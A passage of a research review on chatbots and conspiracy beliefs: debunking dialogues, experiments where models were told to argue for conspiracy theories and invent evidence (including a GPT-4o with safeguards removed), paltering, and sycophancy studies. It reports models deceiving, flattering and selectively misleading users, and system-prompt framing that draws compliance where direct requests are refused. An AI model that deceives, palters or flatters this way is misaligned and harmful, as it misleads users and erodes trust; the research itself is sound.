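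| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Participants | Average fall in belief points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Standard debunking dialogue | 333 | 10.9 |
| First | Instructions to inform rather than persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 137 | 13.8 |
| First | Advance warning that the chatbot would try to change the participant's mind | 132 | 9.1 |
| First | A debate between participant and chatbot | 131 | 11.9 |
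| First | Rated sentence without the participant's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| First | First rating before the participant set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| First | Instructions to avoid facts and reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard debunking dialogue | 336 | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, with no conversation | 364 | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 203 | 1.4 |

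Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard dialogue. In it, the chatbot still told participants that it thought the theory was false, but then turned to analogies, stories and feelings. It appealed to empathy in 91% of its opening messages, for example by asking a participant to think about the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The 3.8-point fall in belief may overstate this version's effect, since belief also fell by 1.4 points among people in the second experiment who had only chatted about pets, firefighters or medical care.

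When the researchers told the model to be brief, it kept most of its evidence and cut most of its friendliness, and participants' belief fell at least as much as it had with longer replies. These participants evidently didn't need much warmth to change their minds.

The other comparisons are less conclusive than they look in the table. Each could reliably detect only a loss of at least 6 or 7 points or so, which is more than half of the standard effect. The advance warning, for instance, could have reduced the dialogue's effect by about half without the researchers being able to tell. So the experiment shows that a debunking dialogue still works with disclosure, but it can't rule out that disclosure makes it less effective.

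A single message achieved an estimated 79% of the effect of the whole conversation, and the remaining difference might be due to chance. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from getting a good answer to one's own reasons for believing, which a person could in principle write. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be about as persuasive as the chatbot if they could supply comparable evidence.

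### Whether experts and official sources helped

Costello and colleagues found some evidence that a chatbot can sway people by quoting an institution they distrust, although in theory this should not work. They had another model rate the chatbot's opening messages for 16 tactics, which they combined into five groups. One group covered factual rebuttal, and another covered citing credible sources, mentioning expert consensus and suggesting further reading. The other three covered rapport, storytelling, and appeals to harm and empathy.

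Belief fell by about 4.9 points more when a message scored one standard deviation higher on factual rebuttal, and by 3.2 points more when it scored one standard deviation higher on sources and experts. The three softer approaches made no clear difference. Participants' explanations were broadly consistent with this. Those whose belief had fallen mostly credited facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned the chatbot's expertise or trustworthiness. Some of those whose belief hadn't changed complained of too little evidence, while others thought the chatbot was biased or untrustworthy.

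This doesn't show that distrustful people respond well to official sources, because the researchers didn't decide at random which messages would cite experts. The chatbot probably cites more experts when a theory has been thoroughly investigated several times, and such a theory may be easier to rebut anyway. The rating also doesn't distinguish between a university, a newspaper and the agency that the participant suspects. For example, the chatbot cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, on how hot the steel in the World Trade Center became. Someone who thinks the government destroyed the towers has a reason to discount that source.

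Researchers could settle the matter only by attributing the same fact to the accused institution for some participants, to an outsider for others, and to nobody for the rest. Costello and colleagues include sourcing among the features that future experiments should vary separately.

### Who changed their minds

Trust in AI is the best-tested participant characteristic that makes debunking more or less effective. Costello and colleagues combined the second experiment from *Just the Facts* with both 2024 experiments, which gave them 2,594 people who had rated beforehand how much they generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT. Relative to the control group, the dialogue reduced belief by 10.7 points among people with low trust, 14.1 among those with average trust, and 17.4 among those with high trust.

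"Low" here means one standard deviation below the average, about 2.6 on a seven-point scale, which indicates mild distrust. So the chatbot persuaded many people who were wary of it, though less than it persuaded enthusiasts. The pattern was weaker in the most recent of the three experiments, where it could have arisen by chance. The experiments did not assign participants their level of trust, so people who trust AI may also differ in other ways that made them easier to persuade.

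Other researchers tested whether it matters who participants think they are talking to. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 participants discuss a conspiracy theory or some other poorly supported belief with a chatbot. They described it to some participants as an AI tool and to others as a human expert, and also varied whether it wrote in a human-like tone. Confidence in the beliefs fell, and neither the description nor the tone made a significant difference. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite being perceived as AI, rather than because of it. Neither study supports the idea that chatbots persuade people because people think a machine must be objective.

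Suspicion about a chatbot's motives seems to matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers led some participants to see the chatbot as politically biased before it tried to correct a misconception. Those participants rated it as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations in the stronger version of the manipulation, and came to trust AI chatbots slightly less in general. The misconceptions concerned political and economic issues, not conspiracy theories, but one way to reconcile the findings is that people care less about whether they are talking to a machine than about whose interests they think it serves. If so, a chatbot with a health ministry's logo might do worst among people who distrust the ministry, though Costello and colleagues didn't test one.

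Fairly consistent evidence also suggests that the dialogues work less well on beliefs people consider important. In the 2024 data, the dialogue still worked among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, but the effect was only 5.8 points. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the effect was 9.8 points among people who rated the belief very or extremely important and 14.7 among everyone else, though that difference alone could be chance. Ana Stojanov, who studies generative AI in education, called the smaller effect for deeply rooted beliefs "predictable" in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2024), a collection of specialists' comments on the first study.

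Some participants had already heard arguments against their theory and found them weak. They are probably the closest these experiments come to people with entrenched distrust, because they had dismissed corrections before. The dialogue lowered belief by about 9.4 points among people one standard deviation above average in agreeing that earlier arguments were weak, compared with 16.4 points among those one standard deviation below. However, some participants may have had a good reason to dismiss those arguments, such as holding a theory that was closer to the truth.

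The number of counterarguments people remembered hearing made no difference. The effect also did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats, or between more and less religious people. Even among participants who said nearly all their friends and relatives shared the belief, the dialogue reduced it by 7.3 points.

### Conspiracy theories about recent events

Distrustful people often want answers about events that are only days old, when a chatbot has little evidence to use. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another within days of the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses covered 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all of whom held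 or leaned towards a conspiracy theory about the event.

Half of the participants had a debunking dialogue with a version of Google's Gemini. A quarter read a list of 15 facts with sources, and the rest discussed cats and dogs. The debunking dialogue reduced belief in the participant's own theory by 7.0 points more than the pet conversation after the attack on Trump, and by 7.5 points more after the killing of Kirk. Compared with the list of facts, the differences were 5.6 and 6.5 points. These effects are about half as large as those for older theories.

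After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on facts than it had with older theories. It more often urged people to wait for evidence, asked them what would change their minds, and recommended reliable sources. It still had an effect, which complicates the conclusion that evidence accounts for nearly all of the chatbot's influence. The researchers reasonably suggest that it worked because the believers had little evidence either and weren't yet firmly committed to their theories.

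New events also make errors more likely. In 34 conversations after Kirk's death, the chatbot claimed that nobody had murdered him. A user who already suspected a cover-up could take this as strong evidence of one. Participants also quit the debunking dialogue more often than the alternatives. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit it, compared with 3 who quit the pet conversation and none who quit the list, although the debunking group was only twice the size of each of the others. The researchers counted everyone who quit as unchanged, so the dropouts don't inflate the results.

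These experiments also measured something closer to institutional trust by asking participants how much they trusted the official explanation of the attack, on a ten-point scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The dialogue produced no significant change after the attack on Trump, perhaps because officials had barely offered an explanation. After Kirk's death it raised trust by 5.1 points compared with the pet conversation, or about half a point on the original scale, but its effect was not significantly larger than that of the list of facts. A tailored argument therefore had a clear advantage in reducing the suspicion but not in building trust in the official account. The question was still about one explanation, not the police or the government in general.

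The follow-up surveys included an even more direct measure of distrust, which was whether people expected to be deceived about the next event. Two months after the first attack on Trump, police found another gunman at one of his properties. Participants who had been through the debunking dialogue had roughly half the odds of saying that the truth about the second incident would be hidden from most people. Expecting an institution to hide the truth is a large part of distrusting it, so this is the most promising result of all. However, it comes from only 270 people, in a study that wasn't registered in advance.

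A preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment, three times as large, was less encouraging. The dialogue had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

### From a claim to an institution

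Costello points out in *3 Minutes on Conspiracy Theories* that people who distrust elites, government and institutions are particularly prone to conspiracy theories, so the distrust may well have come first. Someone could then give up the theory but still distrust whatever the institution does next. In the 2024 study, belief in other conspiracy theories also fell, which suggests a more general change, since several of those theories accuse governments. But it fell by only a few points on average, much less than belief in the theory under discussion.

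Most participants didn't give up the theory. After the standard dialogues in *Just the Facts*, average belief was still 69.6 points in the first experiment and 65.9 in the second. Of those who started above 50, only 17% and 23%, respectively, ended below it. A person who moves from 84 to 66 is noticeably less sure that a health agency is hiding deaths, but still thinks it more likely than not. That person would probably still distrust the agency.

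The participants may also have been easier to persuade than the people who worry doctors most. They were paid volunteers who could write coherently and pass attention checks, and 56% of those in *Just the Facts* had a degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over. They didn't know when they enrolled that the study was about conspiracy theories, so they hadn't signed up to have their minds changed. But outside a study, people with strong distrust may never open such a tool.

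Some of the beliefs may not have been very firm. In the comments that Scimex collected, the public health researcher John Kerr mentioned a study that tracked Australians and New Zealanders for seven months and found that some drifted in and out of conspiracy beliefs.

Researchers have clearly shown a rise only in people's trust in the chatbot. In a small extra sample from the 2024 study, 101 people trusted AI more after the debunking dialogue, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but there was no control group. Debunking also raised trust in AI by 0.37 points on the same scale in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), which is mainly about using the same method to promote conspiracy theories. A person could trust ChatGPT more after the dialogue without changing their opinion of the health department.

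In the second experiment of their 2024 study, Costello and colleagues asked participants five questions about institutional trust after the conversation, adapted from OECD guidelines. They used the answers only to test whether the dialogue's effect varied with trust, and found that it reduced conspiracy belief more among people with higher institutional trust. Because the questions came after the conversation, the direction of this relationship is unclear. Trusting people may have been easier to persuade, which would mean the method works least well on the people whose distrust is the problem. Or people whom the chatbot persuaded may then have reported more trust.

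The paper and its supplement don't report the simpler comparison of whether the debunking group trusted institutions more than the control group did. Because participants were randomly assigned to the groups, this would have directly tested whether debunking restores trust. The Kirk experiment also ended with questions about institutions, and the researchers haven't reported an effect on those answers either. The 2024 data are public, so somebody could still make the comparison. They would have to allow for the fact that about a third of the control group had just described their experiences with the American medical system, which may also have affected their trust in institutions.

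## Chatbots instructed to argue for conspiracy theories

Debunking dialogues seem to work mainly because the chatbot supplies facts that answer a believer's own reasons. A chatbot arguing for a false theory should be at a disadvantage because most of the good evidence is against it, but it can invent evidence or mention only the facts that suit its case, and the user may not notice. Costello, Kellin Pelrine of the AI safety research group FAR.AI, and others instructed chatbots to persuade people that a conspiracy theory was true, which the researchers call bunking. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* describes four of these experiments, with 3,996 American adults. The experiments measured belief in conspiracy theories and trust in AI, but not trust in any particular hospital, agency or government.

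### Why the researchers chose undecided people

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then explained why they half believed it and why they doubted it. The researchers kept only those who rated the theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, and randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, the average starting rating was 55.

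Undecided people can move in either direction. Someone whose belief starts at 95 out of 100 has almost no room to become more convinced, so a study of committed believers could measure the effect of debunking but hardly that of bunking (arguing for the conspiracy theory). The researchers could have tested bunking on sceptics and debunking on believers, but those groups differ psychologically in many ways, so nobody could have told whether a stronger effect came from the arguments or the people.

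The experiments excluded people who were already convinced, including most of those whose distrust is entrenched. Someone certain that a health agency hides vaccine deaths, for example, would have been screened out. A chatbot arguing for that theory could barely raise their belief rating, but it might have effects the rating scale doesn't measure, such as giving them better arguments to use on their doctor or settling their decision to refuse a vaccine.

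In the first three experiments, the more inclined participants were to see conspiracies in general, the weaker debunking was relative to bunking. So even if the two methods are about equally powerful among undecided people, bunking may have the advantage among people who are already more suspicious.

### How far belief moved

In every experiment except the third, the system prompt instructed the bunking chatbot to make the most compelling case it could, argue like a confident expert, and invent evidence if necessary. The debunking chatbot had the same instructions, but for arguing against the conspiracy theory. Participants typically sent four or five messages, and in the first three experiments half of the conversations ended within about six minutes.

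| Experiment | Chatbot | Participants | Rise in belief points after bunking | Fall in belief points after debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Second | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Third | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true arguments | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which FAR.AI had removed nearly all the safeguards. It was about as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. The second experiment used the standard model, with the safeguards OpenAI had in place at the time. That model was just as willing to argue for conspiracy theories and about as persuasive.

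Among the 101 people in the first experiment who discussed a theory about COVID-19, belief in the theory rose by 20.5 points after the chatbot argued for it and fell by 17.5 points after the chatbot argued against it.

None of the experiments had a control group that discussed a neutral topic, so the results only compare participants' beliefs before and after the conversation. This is probably a small weakness, because belief barely changed in the control groups of the earlier debunking experiments.

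Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, also found little sign that true claims are naturally more persuasive than false ones. Their participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. When participants never learned whether its advice had been right, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the wrong chatbot only 21% of the time and the right one 67% of the time. The study didn't test beliefs about institutions, but people who ask a chatbot about a government cover-up will also rarely find out afterwards whether it was right.

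### A conversation about chemtrails

One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. This claim is a version of the chemtrails theory, whose believers take the ice-crystal trails behind aeroplanes as evidence of secret spraying. The participant's initial belief rating was 49 out of 100.

The chatbot endorsed the theory in its first reply. It described government spraying programmes, cited supposedly classified documents, and claimed that independent laboratories had found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air. The participant replied, fairly cautiously, that the spraying seemed to affect more than behaviour. The chatbot then discussed illness, damage to ecosystems and why it was wrong to spray people without their consent, and it sympathised with the participant's growing alarm. The participant called it "scary" and later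 wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power". Their confidence after the conversation was 99.

The researchers then disclosed the deception, and a second chatbot rebutted the false claims. The participant's confidence fell to 10, far below where it had started.

This case was extreme, since only 8% of the bunking group in the first experiment moved by 40 points or more. Someone who goes from 49 to 99 to 10 in one sitting may also be reporting whatever the last speaker argued rather than a settled belief. Still, a conversation about one claim had turned into a complaint about people in power. That complaint comes close to institutional distrust, but nobody asked whether it persisted after the belief weakened.

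### Telling the chatbot to use only true arguments

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but bunking raised belief by only 4.6 points.

Part of the reason is that in about 15% of the bunking conversations, the chatbot didn't really argue for the theory. The researchers read 60 of these and found that it had often begun by promoting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate facts. Belief fell by about 14 points in the 15%, so it must have risen by roughly 8 points in the rest for the overall average to be a rise of 4.6. About half of the improvement therefore came from the chatbot not arguing for the theory, and half from its being less persuasive when it did.

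The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately, and they compared its results with those of earlier participants, who were about eleven years older on average. The age gap probably doesn't explain much, since debunking had nearly the same effect in all three experiments.

The researchers acknowledge that anyone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can leave the instruction out. The instruction is more useful to a developer who doesn't want to deceive people but whose chatbot might otherwise invent evidence for a user's theory.

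### How true statements can mislead

The truthful chatbot still raised belief a little while making few false claims. An automated fact-checker gave its claims an average accuracy score of 90 out of 100, compared with 91 for the debunking chatbot and 77 for the standard bunking chatbot. Even when the chatbot was free to lie, its persuasiveness did not depend on lying. In the most accurate quarter of bunking conversations, belief still rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment and 9.7 in the second.

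Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are each true. Suppose a parent asks whether the government is hiding how dangerous vaccines are. A chatbot could truthfully reply that Congress restricted lawsuits against vaccine manufacturers in 1986, and that a federal programme has since paid billions of dollars to people who claimed vaccine injuries. It could leave out that the programme has compensated roughly one person for every million doses distributed, and that many payments were settlements in which nobody established that the vaccine had caused the injury. The parent would be misled, and checking each statement in the reply would turn up nothing false.

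Paltering works because people usually assume that a helpful speaker would mention anything important. Checking the individual statements doesn't help, and may even make the argument more convincing, as it seems to have done for Joe Riley.

A chatbot's developer or owner may encourage paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, without asking for it. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave language models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a short summary. They used 160 scenarios from eight fields, including healthcare. They then repeated each request with a system prompt that gave the model a job at an institution and a goal, such as persuading more people to enrol. The models hardly ever dropped the unfavourable facts, but they put the favourable ones earlier and chose more flattering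 words, as a salesman does when he describes a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

The researchers analysed only the summaries, so they can't say how much the slant would affect a reader's beliefs or trust. A chatbot discussing a conspiracy theory also has far more than six facts to choose from, so it has more opportunity to leave some out. But their scenarios resemble one that distrustful patients might meet, in which a hospital or health agency runs a chatbot with a target for uptake. A patient who noticed the slant would have good reason to distrust the institution more.

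### Which newer models complied

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models, which again had permission to invent evidence. When instructed to argue for the conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it. Belief fell by 14 points among the people GPT-5.2 had been instructed to persuade, at least as large a fall as GPT-4o had produced when instructed to debunk. GPT-4o, from the same company, had readily complied with instructions to argue for a theory, so a developer can evidently train a model not to comply.

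Other tests rank the models differently. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, 2025) introduced a measure of whether a model tries to persuade someone of something harmful, regardless of whether it succeeds. FAR.AI applied the measure to later models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, such as radicalisation, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of the time when asked to argue for conspiracy theories or for AI controlling people, though earlier versions had hardly refused at all.

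*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, 2026) describes a test of six chatbots on their companies' own websites. In November 2025, researchers asked each chatbot 30 times, in plain terms, for health disinformation, such as an argument that vaccines cause autism. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never produced any. Copilot and Meta AI produced it in 47% of attempts, and Grok in 63%.

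Claude and Gemini refused blunt requests from users, but slightly different versions of them mostly argued for conspiracy theories when a system prompt told them to. The topics also differed, but a plausible explanation is that a request for a false article about vaccines is easy to recognise, whereas a developer's instruction to argue one side of a contested claim looks more like a routine task. If so, passing one kind of test is weak evidence that a model would pass the other.

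Nobody appears to have repeated the bunking experiment with newer models. The closest published result comes from Anthropic's July 2026 safety tests, in which its model Claude Opus 5 continued to refuse to run harmful influence campaigns. This is only mildly reassuring, because running a campaign is a different task from talking one person into a conspiracy theory.

Better safeguards at the large companies also wouldn't stop someone from using another model. In a small student project, Begmuratov tested four models that anyone can download, and they argued for conspiracy theories in 85–100% of cases.

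### Correcting the deception

To correct the new beliefs of people in the bunking groups, the researchers first told them that the chatbot might have made things up. Participants then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it.

People whom the chatbot had deceived and then corrected believed the theory less than they had at the start. In the first experiment, belief fell by almost 18 points from its level just after the chatbot had argued for the theory, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by almost 15 points, to about 3 points below the starting level.

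The correction took place under unusually good conditions. It came within minutes, before participants had repeated the claims to friends or acted on them. The researchers admitted the deception themselves, which gave participants a strong reason to reconsider and perhaps hinted at what rating to give next. The correcting chatbot also had access to what the first one had said. A doctor who sees a patient weeks later has none of these advantages and, like Riley's oncologist, may not know that the patient has been consulting a chatbot. A correction that addresses only false claims could also miss paltering, which has to be corrected by supplying the missing context.

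Another approach is to warn people beforehand. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning, a few sentences long, that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate, may be following instructions to persuade, and may present one side of an issue. A more specific version also told participants which side the chatbot was instructed to argue. As the title indicates, the warning gave some protection, but the study tested it on political questions, not conspiracy theories.

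Such a warning might also make people resist a chatbot that is telling the truth, although the one Costello and colleagues gave before debunking dialogues had no clear effect. Testing the same warning in one study on chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories and chatbots that debunk them would be worthwhile, since the warning is useful only if it makes the first less persuasive by more than it does the second.

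### Large changes and public posts

Bunking and debunking had similar average effects but changed people's minds in different ways. In the first experiment, 16% of the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, twice the share in the bunking group. Small and moderate shifts were more common after bunking. Bunking persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it. Debunking persuaded fewer people, but more of them abandoned the theory almost entirely.

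This is encouraging if the aim is to get people to drop a theory altogether, but less so for medical decisions, where moderate doubt may be enough to change what someone does. A parent who thinks a vaccine cover-up is 60% likely rather than 45% likely hasn't become a committed believer, but might well postpone the vaccination. This is a guess, because the experiments didn't follow anyone's decisions.

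In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a hypothetical social media post about their theory before the conversation and another after it, and rated how likely they would be to share each. Five language models rated how far each post supported the theory, and the researchers combined this with the likelihood of sharing. Debunking changed what people would say publicly more than bunking did.

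People may be reluctant to promote a theory under their own name, even after a chatbot has made it seem more plausible, because doing so could embarrass them. GPT-5.2 may also account for part of the difference. The main analysis grouped participants by the chatbot's instructions, so people whom GPT-5.2 had talked out of a theory still counted in the bunking group. Participants also wrote these posts in a survey, where their friends would not see them.

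### Why people preferred the chatbot that misled them

Participants in the first experiment thought the bunking chatbot gave them more new information than the debunking one (an average of 6.2 against 5.1 on a ten-point scale), made stronger arguments and was more collaborative. They didn't see it as more biased. Their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and by 0.37 after debunking. The second experiment showed the same pattern.

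The researchers suggest that participants had chosen theories they partly believed, so the debunking chatbot had to contradict them while the bunking chatbot could agree with them. Invented evidence is also bound to be new to the user. Whatever the reason, users' ratings would have favoured the chatbot that was misleading them, which is a problem for developers who use such ratings to judge or train their products.

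The differences in trust were small, and participants reported their trust before they learned that the chatbot had deceived them. Some may have trusted AI much less afterward.

The first experiment also measured something closer to institutional distrust, using a questionnaire about conspiracies in general. One statement, for example, was that scientists suppress evidence to deceive the public. Agreement rose after bunking and fell after debunking, even though each conversation had been about one theory. This suggests that bunking can make people somewhat more suspicious of the powerful in general. But the questionnaire doesn't name particular institutions, and someone could agree that scientists sometimes deceive the public while still trusting their own hospital.

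### Persuasion to order and ordinary use

The chatbots in these experiments were instructed to persuade, and most were allowed to lie. Ordinary assistants aren't given these instructions, so the results tell us more about what a propagandist or a dishonest seller of cancer cures could achieve with a chatbot than about the effects of everyday use.

Chatbots do much better in tests that don't instruct them to argue for conspiracy theories. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The test used questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The test did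 not measure what users believed or whom they trusted after reading the answers.

An honest system prompt doesn't eliminate the risk. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that the usual training on human approval was associated with more frequent and more harmful paltering, which means misleading people with selectively true statements. Chatbots can also be sycophantic without being told to promote a theory.

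It is also unclear whether the effects would be as large for medical choices as for conspiracy theories. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about health, finance or public policy, in studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one version, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, much as in the truthful bunking experiment. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and between countries. Its use of manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how well it persuaded people, so counting them in a transcript can't replace measuring the effect on the user.

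Distrustful users can themselves ask a chatbot for the strongest case that a treatment is a fraud. Unlike the participants, they would know they had asked for only one side. They might remember this while reading the answer but forget it a month later, like the students in Hovland and Weiss's experiment.

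## Chatbots that agree with the user

The AI tools that Joe Riley used may simply have agreed with him. As far as anyone knows, nobody instructed them to argue against his treatment. Researchers have measured how sycophancy affects political opinions, personal quarrels and decisions about money, and others have tested whether chatbots accept a patient's false diagnosis. None of the main experiments measured trust in a hospital, health agency or government.

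### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, then talked briefly with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate the participant's perspective, and another to question it and open the participant up to alternatives. A third version had no instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

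*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an agreeable chatbot made people's views about 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.0 points. A disagreeable chatbot made views 2.3 points less extreme than the control group's. A chatbot without instructions didn't significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with 1,019 people and GPT-5. Across the experiments, participants enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and preferred to use them. They considered the agreeable ones unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Both kinds had instructions to take a side, but participants seem to have noticed this only when the chatbot disagreed with them.

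A chatbot can agree by praising the user's opinion or by supplying facts that support it. The third experiment tested these separately, with 1,183 people and models from three companies. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Praise mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

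So a developer could remove the compliments without removing most of the influence. This fits the debunking experiments, in which belief fell much less when the chatbot avoided facts. It also means that the paltering described earlier can come from a chatbot that is merely agreeable.

### Why disagreement had such a small effect

The disagreeable chatbot moderated opinions by only 2.3 points, while the 2024 debunking dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs by 12 to 17 points. One difference is that the debunking chatbot had to rebut a participant's reasons for believing one specific theory, whereas Rathje and colleagues told theirs to question a view and suggest alternatives.

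The topics matter too. A chatbot can show someone who believes the government staged an attack that some of the factual claims behind that belief are wrong. But it can't refute a preference, and someone who supports gun control may know the facts and care more about preventing shootings than about the freedom to own a gun.

The results are also hard to compare because the studies used different measures. The believers in the debunking studies started high on the scale, so their scores had a lot of room to fall. Extremity measures how far an opinion is from the middle of the scale, so people who started near the middle could hardly become less extreme. A 2-point change in extremity is still small, but it may not be as weak an effect as it looks.

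Perceived bias may also have made the disagreeable chatbot less persuasive, since people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased. But *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song et al., 2026) found that participants had less trust in a chatbot that opposed their views than in the others, yet it shifted their opinions more.

This may not hold for people with the firmest views. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) analysed conversations between 336 participants and chatbots that argued from a political stance. Moderate, open-minded people seemed easier to convince, while some with more extreme views held firm when the chatbot disagreed. The researchers inferred this from reading the conversations and call it exploratory, so it is only weak evidence of how people with entrenched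 distrust would respond.

### Personal disputes

Unlike a political question, which may have no right answer, a quarrel can have one person who is plainly in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

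On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On everyday requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a gap of 48 points. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

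The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read one AI reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns.

People who received the flattering reply felt more strongly that they were in the right than those who received the critical one, by about 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1 to 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and half a point in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those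 who had been flattered.

Participants also trusted the flattering model more, rating its competence and integrity about 6 to 9% higher. Many described it as objective or fair when it had only agreed with them. Seeing the adviser as objective made the flattery more influential. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much.

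The experiments compared a chatbot that endorsed the user's behaviour with one that disapproved of it. They included no neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite, rather than from flattery making them more stubborn. The disputes were also personal, and the experiments measured how people judged their own conduct and how much they trusted the chatbot, not how much they distrusted institutions.

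### Decisions with and without an ordinary chatbot

People at home usually choose between an ordinary chatbot and no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested that choice with 1,510 Americans in March 2026. Each participant completed ten of thirty decision tasks, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest, or what tax somebody owed.

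After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then decided straight away, and in others they first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot's instructions imitated an ordinary product such as ChatGPT, and in some versions they also told it to help users feel confident in their leaning.

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the user was already inclined to do. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted its effect, 82% had expected it to push people apart. The more agreeable version raised supporting considerations 77% of the time and left people about as far apart as they would have been without AI.

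The most likely explanation is that slanted advice can still contain something the user hadn't considered. The ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, and opinions converged more when it gave more facts. Users may also expect some flattery and discount it, which matters for theories such as the one in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026).

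This is the best evidence that everyday use may be less harmful than the experiments with specially instructed chatbots suggest. It is consistent with Rathje and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o without instructions didn't make political views significantly more extreme. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports a similar argument by the Financial Times' data editor, that AI tends to move users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement.

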